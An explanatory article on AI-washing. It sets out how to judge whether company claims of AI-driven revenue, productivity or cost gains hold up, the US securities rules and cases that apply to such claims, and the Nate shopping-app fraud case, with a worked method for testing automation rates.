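# Telling real AI gains from AI-washing in company performance claims

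## What it means to attribute a company's results to AI

AI-washing means overstating what a company's artificial intelligence (AI) can do, how much the company uses it, or what it has achieved. The term comes from "greenwashing", which means exaggerating the environmental merits of a product or company. Companies now credit AI with higher revenue, higher productivity and smaller workforces. Some of these claims are accurate, but investors, customers and economists struggle to tell which, because the relevant records are usually kept inside the company. Even with complete records, they would still need to estimate how the company would have done without AI to judge its effect on results.

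The term "AI washing" dates from at least 2017. In a press release of 18 July that year, Gartner (2017), a technology research company, accused many software vendors of AI washing and explained the term by comparing it with greenwashing, though Gartner may not have coined it. Popular accounts say that the AI Now Institute, a research institute at New York University, first defined the term in 2019. The institute's report for that year is an unlikely source, because *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) discusses communities and workers who resist harmful uses of AI rather than marketing.

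Gartner complained that more than 1,000 vendors called themselves AI vendors or said their products used AI, and that buyers could not tell them apart. By the time of Axios' *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019), the concern had spread to start-ups that presented human work as AI. One example was Engineer.ai, which had raised nearly $30 million to automate app design but, according to Axios, was secretly using human developers overseas. More recently, "AI-washing" has also come to describe employers blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes.

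### Capability, use and effect

Calder, an invented company, prepares customs declarations for importers. This year it gave its clerks an AI system that reads invoices. Its managers could make a capability claim, that the system can do something: "Our AI can fill in a customs declaration from a photograph of an invoice." They could make a use claim, that the company uses the system: "Our clerks prepare seven in ten declarations with AI." Or they could make an effect claim, that using the system changed a result such as cost or revenue: "AI raised our revenue by 12% this year."

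A trial on a batch of unfamiliar invoices would test the capability claim, and checking the system's logs would test the use claim. Neither would be much evidence about what caused revenue to grow, because the AI could process every declaration while the growth came from somewhere else.

In *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, Elsayed (2026) sorts AI-washing into types, most of which concern capability or use. For instance, a company renames a rules-based workflow "AI-powered" or advertises a service as fully autonomous while people do part of the work. One type is closer to a false claim about effects. A company adds a basic ready-made model to its product, but the model changes no outcome. The company does have and use AI, and only the suggestion that the AI makes a difference is false.

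### The comparison behind an attribution

Attribution assigns a stated part of a change in a company's results to AI rather than to other causes. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a handbook on measuring the effects of public programmes, gives a formula that applies equally to a business:

α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0)

Here α is the effect, Y is the result, and P is 1 if the company uses AI and 0 if it does not. Calder's accounts show the result with AI, but nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what the result would have been in the same period without it. Every claim about AI's effect depends on a guess at that number, even when the managers have never thought about it.

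Last year Calder sold 100,000 declarations at $100 each, for revenue of $10 million. This year revenue rose 12% to $11.2 million. But Calder also raised its price to $104, gained the customers of a rival that closed, hired 5% more clerks, and installed new billing software. Crediting AI with the whole 12% assumes that, without AI, revenue would have stayed at $10 million despite these changes. If revenue would have reached $11.2 million without AI, then AI added nothing to it, and if it would have reached $11 million, AI added $200,000.

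The World Bank handbook calls the before-and-after comparison a "counterfeit" counterfactual, and its example shows how the comparison can understate or overstate an effect. Farmers receive small loans to buy fertiliser, and their rice yield rises from 1,000 to 1,100 kilograms per hectare. The loans added more than 100 kilograms if a drought that year would otherwise have pushed the yield below 1,000, and less if better weather accounted for part of the rise.

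Subtracting the known causes from Calder's figure one at a time does not isolate AI's effect. Removing the price rise leaves 7.7% growth in declarations sold. With 5% more clerks, that is 2.6% more declarations per clerk. The billing software may have produced some of that 2.6%. So may the rival's closure, if clerks who used to wait for work now have a full day. The subtraction may also remove some of AI's effect, since customers perhaps accepted the higher price because AI made the service quicker. The same difficulty arises for whole economies. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma points to evidence that remote work and other factors explain the rise in productivity since 2021 better than AI does.

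The 2.6% is a change in labour productivity, which means output or value added per worker or per hour. (Value added is sales less the cost of what the firm buys from other firms.) Calder's revenue per employee rose by more, 6.7%, because prices went up, so a company that quotes revenue per employee as "productivity" may be counting its own price increases. Total factor productivity is the output that the measured amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Suppose Calder's stock of equipment and software grew by 10%, and labour makes up 70% of its costs and capital 30%. The additional labour then accounts for 3.5 points of the growth in output and the additional capital for 3 points, which leaves growth in total factor productivity of a little over 1%. That remainder includes the effects of all unmeasured factors, including better management and luck, so it does not isolate the effect of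 AI either.

Comparing Calder with a firm that did not adopt AI risks selection bias, the error that arises when adopters already differ from non-adopters in ways that affect the result. Large, profitable firms can afford to experiment. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared 2,094 US public companies as they stood in early 2016. Those that employed AI staff at some point in the years to 2024 were already larger, older (29.0 years on average against 22.5) and more profitable than those that never did. Someone who simply compared the two groups today would credit AI with advantages that came before it.

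Randomly assigning AI to some workers and not others removes the problem, on average, when the groups are large enough. When researchers cannot randomise, they use difference-in-differences, which subtracts a comparison group's change from the adopters' change, or an instrumental variable. An instrumental variable is something that shifts AI adoption but affects the result only through adoption.

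### From a faster task to higher profit

Much of the evidence on AI at work concerns tasks, while effect claims usually concern money. A faster task raises profit only if workers put the saved time to use, customers buy the additional output, the price holds, and the gain exceeds the cost of the AI. (A firm can also employ fewer people, in which case saved wages take the place of additional sales.)

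Suppose we knew that, without AI, the same clerks at Calder would have sold 104,600 declarations this year at $105 each. The middle column of the table gives true statements measured against that scenario. The right-hand column gives the false claim that results from inferring more from each number than it supports.

| Step | True at Calder | False |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Typing up an invoice takes 25% less time | "AI saves our clerks 25% of their day" |
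| Time put to use | The clerks have 10% of their day back | "We can handle 11% more declarations" |
| Output sold | The clerks can handle 5% more declarations | "AI raised our sales volume by 5%" |
| Price held | Calder sells 3% more declarations | "AI raised our revenue by 3%" |
| Cost deducted | AI raised revenue by 2%, or about $218,000 | "AI raised our profit by $218,000" |

Typing up invoices fills 40% of a clerk's day, so making it 25% faster frees only 10% of the day. The clerks spend a little under half of that time on more declarations, and customers want only some of the extra. Rivals have bought similar systems, and competition lowers the price by a dollar. The additional revenue is $218,000, but licences, set-up and checking the AI's work cost $240,000. Calder's managers can truthfully report that the task is 25% faster and revenue rose 12%, even though AI lowered the year's profit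 by about $22,000.

In survey data, too, time savings shrink as they are averaged over more work and more people. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 and asked how generative AI, which produces text, images or code, had changed the time their tasks took. The reported saving reached 11.8% for problem-solving and data analysis. It was 3.8% across all the work of people who had used AI in the previous week, and 1.4% across the whole workforce, including non-users. About half of the users reported almost no change.

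Suh and Oh then asked the users how much they now produced, with their output before AI set at 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, effectively zero. Workers had mainly used the saved time as slack during the working day. Time saved and output were both the workers' own estimates, and careless answers would weaken any true correlation between them. The finding is therefore better evidence that saved time does not automatically become output than that it never does. Managers also play a part. Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that most companies have not worked out what to do after giving their staff AI tools.

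Loran (2026), in *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*, contrasts that 80% with the 37% of organisations that see any effect on earnings before interest and tax. The first figure is a share of employees and the second a share of organisations, so the gap between them does not measure lost value. The figures are consistent with many workers saving time and few firms turning that time into profit. The cost of AI also reduces any profit, and The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* describes British firms whose investment is outpacing their returns.

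### Why managers overstate and outsiders cannot easily check

Start-ups that overstate their AI are rewarded with funding, Brandon Purcell, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Axios in 2019. For listed companies, the reward may be a higher share price. Li compared how much managers talked about their AI investments in quarterly earnings calls with the share of AI-related jobs in employees' résumés at 721 US companies outside the technology sector. More AI talk was associated with a small rise in the share price over the three days around the announcement, but more AI staff was not. After ChatGPT launched, companies whose chief executives had the most personal wealth tied to the share price increased their AI talk far more than companies whose chief executives had the least, with no clear matching rise in AI staff.

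The reward seems to be temporary. In Li's data, AI talk that was not followed by AI hiring was associated with weaker returns over 270 and 360 days. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of listed companies in China, likewise finds that the heaviest overstaters' gains came in the first three to six months after disclosure. Investors also do not reward every AI story. Ma and colleagues, whose work appears in Fortune, found that share prices on average barely moved when companies announced AI-related layoffs. Managers may still expect a reward that does not come, and those who plan to sell shares soon have little reason to care if the price falls the following year.

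Outsiders can seldom disprove a false claim about AI gains. Public accounts show Calder's revenue, but not minutes per declaration, how the clerks spend the time they save, or what the AI costs to supervise. Reporting on AI is also voluntary and lacks a standard framework, according to a post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2024), so two firms can both say that they "use AI" and mean quite different things. More than 200 AI ethics principles and guidelines had been published by 2023, according to a Fortune article that compares AI-washing with greenwashing (2026), but voluntary principles give investors no common way to measure a gain. The law forbids some false statements, subject to tests such as whether they are material (important enough that a reasonable investor would consider them), but proving a statement false still requires evidence that public accounts leave out.

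Company statements about AI still carry some information. Cao, Liu and colleagues, in *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, found that what US companies write about AI in their annual reports closely tracks their advertisements for AI jobs. Li also found that companies that talk more about AI tend to hire more AI staff. But when Li compared each company with itself over time, those that began to talk more about AI did not go on to hire more AI staff. Such statements can therefore help an investor identify companies that invest in AI, but may be a poor guide to whether an increase in a company's talk about AI reflects anything new.

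### Gains that go unseen

The opposite error is to conclude that AI had no effect because the accounts show no gain. At Calder, output per clerk would have fallen slightly this year without AI, since the firm hired faster than its business grew. With AI, it rose, even though AI did not pay for itself. If a large customer had also left, revenue might have stayed flat, and a before-and-after comparison would have missed AI's contribution. Competition also hides gains, because a firm that passes its savings on to customers through lower prices takes in less revenue.

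Workers have reasons not to tell their employers how much time AI saves them. Loran writes that when employers cite AI as the reason for cutting jobs, showing how much time it saves can feel like "drafting your own redundancy". She describes an executive assistant who used AI more than her boss knew and feared that it would replace her. The slack that Suh and Oh found also benefits workers in a way that productivity statistics leave out, since users who saved more time reported greater job satisfaction even when their output had not changed.

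Null results need the same care. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated that AI chatbots saved workers 3% of their time on average, yet found no significant change in earnings or recorded hours and ruled out effects larger than 1%. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the later version of the study, again found no change and ruled out effects above 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch, though employers had reorganised tasks and created new ones, such as overseeing AI. Output or quality could have improved without changing earnings or hours. A company that has made such a gain may also prefer to say nothing, because customers who learn that the work costs less will ask for a lower price.

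## What US securities rules require companies to say about AI

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has no disclosure rule specific to AI. Listed companies that write about AI in their annual reports follow the same rules as for any other subject. A separate ban on fraud covers statements to investors in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in unlisted companies. A chief executive who discusses the company's AI on an earnings call does not have to cover the topics required in an annual report, but may still commit fraud by making false claims.

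### What an annual report must cover

Regulation S-K sets out what companies must disclose, apart from their accounts, in annual and quarterly reports, proxy statements (sent to shareholders before a vote) and share offering documents. Its items range from the description of the business to executive pay, as Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K* explains.

Item 101, which covers the business description, requires a company to describe any material AI product that it sells or depends on to deliver its service. Under Item 105, which covers risk factors, a company might warn that a rival's chatbot could take its customers. Item 303, which covers management's discussion and analysis, comes closest to requiring companies to attribute their results to specific causes. When a line in the accounts changes materially from year to year, managers must explain the underlying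 reasons in words and numbers. For revenue, they must also say how much of the change came from prices, volumes or new products.

If Calder, the invented customs company, were listed, its managers could not attribute the 12% rise in revenue to AI in the annual report without also disclosing that prices rose 4% and volume 7.7%. Readers would then learn that about a third of the growth came from higher prices. The item gives much less guidance on explaining the rise in volume. It calls for reasons but sets no method for working them out, so managers could give AI most of the credit without showing a comparison.

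Managers often prefer metrics of their own, such as the share of customer queries that a chatbot resolves, to figures from the accounts. SEC guidance issued in January 2020 does not require companies to publish such metrics, but a company that does should define each one, explain how it is calculated, and say why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. If the company later changes the calculation, it should consider disclosing the change, the reasons and the effect. The definition of a chatbot's "resolution rate" matters because a query may count as resolved when the customer gives up and closes the window.

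Most of these duties apply only to material information. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins (2026) cites the Supreme Court's test, which requires a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable investor would find the information important. He argues that the information must at least help investors evaluate their financial returns. For uncertain events, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect, according to *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026). A plan to replace half of a company's support staff with AI could therefore be material well before it is certain. A small misstatement can also be material if it hides a larger problem.

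Velikodny goes further and writes that the SEC has treated AI disclosures as material in themselves "in many contexts". No rule establishes this, and his examples are mainly cases where AI was central to what the firm was selling. He later urges the SEC to adopt that treatment as its next step, which suggests it is not already the law.

### When a false claim is fraud

Rule 10b-5, made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, is the main ban on securities fraud. To win a case over a statement about AI, the SEC must prove that the statement was false or misleading, that it was material, and that the speaker acted with intent or recklessness. Recklessness means an extreme departure from ordinary care, where the danger of misleading investors was known or obvious. For some misleading statements in the sale of securities, the SEC can instead use Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933,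 parts of which require only negligence.

In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements only if it makes something else the company said misleading. A company can therefore stay silent about a failed AI project unless another rule requires it to report the failure. But it tells a half-truth if it advertises the project's savings without disclosing that it has since rehired the staff.

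Shareholders can sue under Rule 10b-5 too, but they must also show that they relied on the statement and that the deception caused their loss. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires their complaint to contain specific facts that support a strong inference of intent or recklessness, and it generally bars them from demanding the company's records until a judge has decided that the case may proceed. Shareholders therefore usually have to prepare the complaint without the records that would settle a claim about AI's effect. Their lawyers rely instead on former employees, reports by investors who have bet against the shares, and whatever the company later admits.

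Investment advisers face a stricter standard than listed retailers or software companies, which have no equivalent duty to substantiate on demand what their managers say about AI. Under the SEC's Marketing Rule, a registered adviser may advertise a material statement of fact only if it reasonably believes it can substantiate the statement when the SEC asks. An adviser that cannot back up a claim about AI may therefore break the rule even if the SEC never proves the claim false. In 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle charges over claims about their own use of AI (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026). Nicodemus (2026), in *By creating a new AI and exams position*, sees a new SEC post as a possible sign of tougher enforcement of the rule.

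### Puffery and predictions

Puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, is one of two defences that protect much of what companies say about AI. "Our AI is world-class" is probably puffery, because nobody could check it. Claims that give a percentage are seldom puffery.

The other is the safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which Congress created in the 1995 Act. It protects plans and projections in shareholder suits if the company identified them as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, shareholders lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the prediction was false. The safe harbour does not cover statements about the past or present, statements made in an initial public offering, or cases brought by the SEC.

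In September 2023, a federal judge in Ohio allowed part of a shareholder suit against Upstart, an online lender, to proceed. Upstart had told investors that its AI model had a significant advantage over models based on traditional credit scores and could respond dynamically to changes in the economy. Shareholders alleged that the model failed to respond this way when conditions worsened in 2022. The judge found Upstart's statements about these abilities specific enough to support a claim, but dismissed the parts of the suit that rested on vaguer praise. At that stage a judge assumes the facts shareholders allege are true, so the ruling did not establish that the model had failed.

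Tesla's shareholders lost at the same stage a year later. They had challenged, among other statements, Elon Musk's forecasts of when the company's cars would drive themselves. In February 2019, he predicted that the software would have all its self-driving features by the end of that year. It did not, but a federal judge in California treated forecasts of this kind as protected from liability and found too little in the complaint to support the other claims.

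An older case against Zillow, a property website, concerned the causes of its improved results. The case involved a pricing algorithm, though few people at the time called it an AI case. Zillow bought and resold houses, and it credited better results to what it called durable operational improvements. Shareholders alleged that the gains owed much to rising house prices and cuts in renovation work, and that staff were adding to the algorithm's prices to buy more houses. In December 2022 a federal judge in Seattle let much of the suit go ahead. Crediting a real gain to the wrong cause can therefore be enough for a fraud claim, at least where a company's own records allegedly pointed to a different cause.

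Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks shareholder class actions with Stanford Law School, counted seven AI-related suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Some shareholders complain of the reverse of AI-washing. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) describes a suit in which shareholders allege that Reddit played down the harm Google's use of AI was doing to Reddit's business.

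### "AI cut our support costs by 30%"

Suppose Calder also runs a customer help desk. The desk cost $1 million last year and $700,000 this year, after the company installed a chatbot. The chief executive says on an earnings call that "AI cut our support costs by 30%".

The sentence is too specific to be puffery, and it is about the past, so the safe harbour does not cover it. The chief executive would have had more protection saying "AI is transforming our support" or, with suitable warnings, "we expect AI to cut our support costs by 30% by 2028". An effect claim about money already saved is one of the easiest kinds to sue over, if someone can find out it is false.

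Calder's internal records break the fall down as follows.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recorded fall in support costs | $300,000 |
| Saved because a clearer website led to fewer queries | −$100,000 |
| Work moved to a contractor and charged to another department | −$60,000 |
| Chatbot licences and checking, charged to the technology budget | −$50,000 |
| Saving from the chatbot | $90,000 |

The help desk's recorded costs fell by 30%, but the chatbot saved only 9% of last year's costs. If Calder's annual profit is about $1 million, the $210,000 difference is about a fifth of it, and a reasonable investor would probably care. The same overstatement at a large bank would be too small to matter by amount alone.

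Whether it was fraud depends mainly on what the chief executive knew. An executive who had read the breakdown and still said 30% would have little defence. One who relied in good faith on a careful estimate that proved wrong would probably not be liable under Rule 10b-5, and one who credited AI without asking anybody falls somewhere in between. Adding "we believe" would help only a little. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share-offering documents, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear.

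To support the sentence, Calder would need to have on file, from before the call:

- a definition of "support costs", listing the accounts it includes and applied in the same way to both years
- the number and type of customer queries in each year
- payments to contractors, and any support work that moved to other departments
- the full cost of the chatbot, including set-up, licences and the staff who check its answers
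- logs of the queries that the chatbot finished without a person, and of how many of those customers came back with the same problem
- an estimate of what support would have cost without the chatbot, ideally from giving it to some customers before others
- a note of who calculated the 30% and what the chief executive had read

Companies already keep most of these records, but estimating what costs would have been without the chatbot takes extra work. Calder may not be able to make that estimate later if every customer got the chatbot on the same day. No SEC rule requires Calder to assemble such a file for a sentence on an earnings call. Its auditors check the accounts, so they could confirm the $700,000 without testing whether AI caused the fall.

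### The dispute over AI-specific rules

According to EconoTimes, the SEC staff who review company filings said in June 2024 that, when reading statements about AI, they would consider whether a company discussed AI's risks to and effects on its own business, described uses it had planned or begun, and had a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects. A successful trial of the chatbot, for example, might give Calder a reasonable basis to forecast savings. The staff said their statement created no new obligations.

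The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress set up to advise the agency, wanted more. On 4 December 2025 it adopted a recommendation by 14 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). The recommendation has three parts:

- Companies should define what they mean by "artificial intelligence".
- They should disclose how the board oversees AI, if it does.
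- They should report separately on how they deploy AI and, where material, on its effects on internal operations and on consumers.

Under the recommendation described in Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), companies could write their own definition of AI or borrow one from a statute or a standards body. They would disclose AI's effects on internal operations, including job cuts and retraining, and on consumers. An airline, for example, might explain how AI influences its fares. The committee suggested a transition period of up to a year and wanted to use existing parts of Regulation S-K. Ervine's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) quotes a draft that lists the items on the business, legal proceedings, cybersecurity and management's discussion, but not risk factors. The D&O Diary faults the recommendation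 for not expressly requiring companies to disclose the risks of AI, including those from competitors' and suppliers' use of it.

The committee argued mainly that investors cannot compare companies whose disclosures are "uneven and inconsistent". It cited figures showing that 40% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, provide AI-related disclosures, while 60% view AI as a material risk. Those figures are hard to reconcile because a company usually reveals that it considers something a material risk by disclosing it. The source was presumably counting different kinds of disclosure.

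The evidence on board oversight is clearer, though the counts differ in sample and method. The committee put the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing board oversight of AI at 15%. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Glass Lewis, 2026) found that 54% of the largest 100 companies disclosed it in 2025. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) cites a much broader review in which only 245 of more than 3,000 companies, or about 8%, did so. An investor in a smaller company will probably learn little about who supervises its AI.

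Atkins opposed the recommendation on the day of the vote. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, Atkins (2025) argued that existing rules already let companies tell investors how AI affects their financial results, risks and business model, and that the SEC should not write detailed requirements for "every 'new thing'". Commissioner Hester Peirce asked why disclosures should be uniform when companies use AI differently. She also worried that a question about board oversight could push companies to set up a "superfluous" oversight function, The D&O Diary reports. Commissioner Mark Uyeda warned against using securities law as a backdoor way to regulate AI, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*. Velikodny also thinks the SEC has the legal tools it needs, but he wants it to use them far more aggressively and to require records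 that allow companies' algorithms to be audited.

Atkins is right that a material effect of AI on costs or revenue already belongs in management's discussion. The recommendation would make companies' disclosures easier to compare, and a definition would make it harder for a company to count an old automated phone menu as AI. It would do less to help investors check the claim about Calder's support costs. Calder could define AI, describe its board's oversight and report a 30% saving in the right place, and still not disclose what it assumed support would have cost otherwise. Requiring companies that choose to publish a saving to state the baseline and method behind it would address that problem more directly.

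The SEC has not adopted the recommendation. In January 2026 it began asking for comments on reforming Regulation S-K as a whole, and by July it had received more than 100 letters. Some proposed a "materiality overlay", which would let a company leave out required information that is not material. Atkins said this may be helpful. In a speech on AI in March, he had repeated that "checklists" are no substitute for disclosure based on materiality, as Gunderson Dettmer reports.

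The SEC's other proposals also point towards less mandatory disclosure. In February Atkins floated protection from shareholder suits for companies that fail to report how highly publicised events affect them (Corso, *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*, 2026). In May the SEC proposed to match reporting duties more closely to a company's size and maturity (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Enhancements to Registered Offering Framework and Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Under that proposal, all but the largest companies could forgo risk disclosures, according to the investor alert *The OnRamp Gets Longer* (2026). Another proposal from May would let companies report earnings twice a year instead of quarterly (CHRO Association, *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves*, 2026). If the SEC adopts these changes, investors may have fewer filings in which to check managers' claims about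 AI.

### Who can act on a false claim

David Woodcock, who became the SEC's enforcement director in May 2026, said in an interview on 30 October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. Prentice (2026), in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, quotes him as saying that the "principal concern" is accurate disclosure of material information, and that where it does not happen, "enforcement will be present". He spoke amid worries about an AI bubble and circular deals between AI companies. EconoTimes notes that the interview did not identify any company or filing under review. Woodcock's staff are also watching for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, and that concern extends well beyond the AI industry.

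The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, down from 456 the year before and 583 the year before that. But the law firm WilmerHale, in *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), warns companies against reading this as lower risk. It expects a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics ("super intelligence" is now the federal government's term for AI) to spot anomalies earlier and lead to more frequent, better-targeted requests for documents. These requests matter for claims about AI's effects because the SEC can obtain internal records before it brings a case, which shareholders usually cannot do.

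Outside securities law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims to customers under Section 5 of the FTC Act. It expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If Calder's chatbot supplier promised buyers that "our AI will cut your support costs by 30%", the FTC could ask for the evidence.

In the European Union, the Market Abuse Regulation requires listed companies to publish price-sensitive inside information promptly. It also prohibits anyone from spreading information about securities that they knew or should have known was false. National regulators enforce it, and the Financial Conduct Authority enforces the UK's own version. UK law also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly mislead people to induce them to invest. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover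 for misleading consumers.

The US Justice Department can prosecute false claims about AI as securities fraud or wire fraud, and a conviction can lead to prison. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused meant to defraud, so they could have a strong case against someone who invented the technology or the revenue, but would have a weak one over a careless attribution like Calder's. These laws also cover private start-ups, which generally file no annual reports and whose investors rely heavily on what the founders tell them.

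## Nate: a shopping app accused of passing off human work as AI

Nate was a New York start-up that said its app could complete the checkout on any retail website. When a user tapped "buy" on a pair of trainers, Nate's AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the address and card details, and confirm the order. In April 2025 the SEC sued Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, and federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with fraud. They allege that contractors, mostly in the Philippines, were placing the orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

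### The alleged deception

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger raised over $42 million. Two venture capital funds invested $4 million each in early 2020, and a second round brought in about $34 million by June 2021. In his written pitch, Saniger described an assistant "able to transact online without human intervention", and he told one of the funds that the average order took ten seconds.

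Before the other fund invested, one of its employees asked for Nate's current failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied on 28 February 2020 that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and exceeded 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. He said the 93% to 97% range covered "the automation piece only", excluded problems such as declined cards and sold-out goods, and assumed that Nate's users represented the entire world.

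The employee had asked how often people stepped in, and Saniger answered with a success rate for a hypothetical set of users. The SEC argues that his answer still implied that most purchases needed no human help, when people were completing virtually all of them. His lawyers could reply that he was describing what the technology could do under stated assumptions. That defence would be hard to sustain if a jury accepted the SEC's allegation that Nate had no working AI model at the time.

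The SEC also alleges that engineers kept telling Saniger that the AI did not work. On 11 June 2021, the month the second round closed, an employee confirmed to him in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York puts the rate at "effectively zero percent" in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Prosecutors say that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed purchases. They also say that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard showing the rate and told employees to keep the figure secret, giving as one reason that it was a trade secret.

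Nate did try to build the product. Prosecutors acknowledge that Saniger bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it. According to the indictment, quoted in The National (2025), automating purchases with AI was "always the goal" but "never the reality". The case is about what Saniger told investors in the meantime, since failing to build a product is not fraud.

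Investors who tried the app saw it work. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly. Investors therefore couldn't tell from a successful test purchase whether software or a person had filled in the order form.

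In October 2021 a natural disaster in the Philippines created a backlog of orders, and Saniger had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania, according to the indictment as quoted by PhilSTAR Life. A fully automated service would have had no obvious reason to fall behind. That autumn Nate's engineers also built "bots", simpler programs that can buy only from websites they have been set up to handle. Saniger had said in his pitch that bots crash whenever a shop adds a new product. Yet according to the SEC, Nate then began completing a significant portion of orders without manual work. Its true automation rate may therefore have been well above zero by the end of 2021, though because of the bots rather than the AI that investors had paid for.

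In June 2022 The Information, a technology news site, published an article casting doubt on Nate's use of AI. Nate failed to raise its next funding round and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost almost all of their investment. Saniger had sold $3 million of his own shares to one of those investors in June 2021.

### Where the two cases stand

Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carrying a sentence of up to 20 years. In a separate civil case, the SEC wants him to give up his gains, pay penalties and be barred from managing listed companies.

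Both cases were still at an early stage in June 2026, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of AI fraud cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The SEC had taken more than a year to deliver its complaint to Saniger in Spain through the procedure required by an international treaty, and the first conference in its case was due on 26 June. In the criminal case, pretrial motions were due in September and the judge had set a status conference for 5 November. There appears to be no public report of what happened at that conference, or of a trial date, a plea deal or a verdict.

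### How to test an automation rate

An automation rate is the share of tasks that a system completes without human work. Whether a claimed rate of 95% is true depends on what counts as a task and as human work. Suppose a shopping app receives 1,000 orders in a day, and every customer gets the right goods.

| How the app handled the order | Orders | Contractor's time per order |
|---|---|---|
| Software placed the order alone | 100 | None |
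| Software filled in the form, and a contractor checked it and clicked "buy" | 550 | 1 minute |
| Software got stuck halfway, and a contractor finished the form | 300 | 3 minutes |
| A contractor did everything | 50 | 5 minutes |

The automation rate is 95% if an order counts as automated whenever software did some of the work, 65% if the company ignores the final check, and 10% if an order counts only when nobody touched it. If simple bots placed 80 of the 100 untouched orders, AI alone completed 2% of all orders.

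The company can also change which orders it counts. If it ignores the final check and excludes the 350 orders where the software got stuck or did nothing as "edge cases", all 650 remaining orders count as automated, and the rate is 100%. Prosecutors allege that Saniger told investors that Nate was fully automated except for certain edge cases. Investors can learn little from such a claim unless they know how many orders are excluded.

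A tester should therefore choose both definitions to suit the decision at hand and write them down before looking at any data. A customer who only wants the trainers to arrive may not care about human involvement, but Nate's investors did, because an app that needs no people can grow without hiring. For them, the minute spent on checking counts as human work, since ten times the orders would need ten times the checkers.

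Next, the tester draws a random sample from the complete list of orders, which can be matched against card payments to make sure none are missing. For each sampled order, the logs should show which account entered each piece of information and when. A sample of 200 is enough to measure a rate near 95% to within about three percentage points. A much smaller sample will expose a gap as large as the one alleged at Nate. If 95% of orders needed no human work, the chance of finding five or more manual ones in a random 20 would be below 0.3%. The investors' orders would have been useless as a sample, because Nate allegedly gave those orders special treatment.

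Logs can mislead too, for instance when contractors work through the same account as the software. Payroll records are a separate check. In the example, contractors spend 1,700 minutes, or about 28 hours, on the day's orders. An investor who heard "95% automated" would probably imagine that nobody touched 950 orders and that people placed the other 50 by hand, which would take only about four hours. The company would have to explain the other 24 hours, and it might have a good reason, since contractors may also wait for work or label data to train the AI. A tester should also look for contractors' wages under other headings, such as customer service or research.

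Payroll also shows how much work the software saves, which the automation rates do not. Placing all 1,000 orders by hand would take 83 hours, and the software saves about two-thirds of that. The company has a useful product, so an investor would also be wrong to dismiss it because only 10% of orders were fully automatic.

An outsider without access to records can do less. They can get around a VIP list by ordering from an unfamiliar account. Timing the orders may also help, because a person would usually need much longer than the ten seconds Saniger allegedly claimed, but slow orders are weak evidence of human work because software can also be slow. The dashboard, logs and contractors' invoices would have settled the matter at Nate, and a fund about to invest $4 million can refuse to pay until it sees them.

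### Earlier cases

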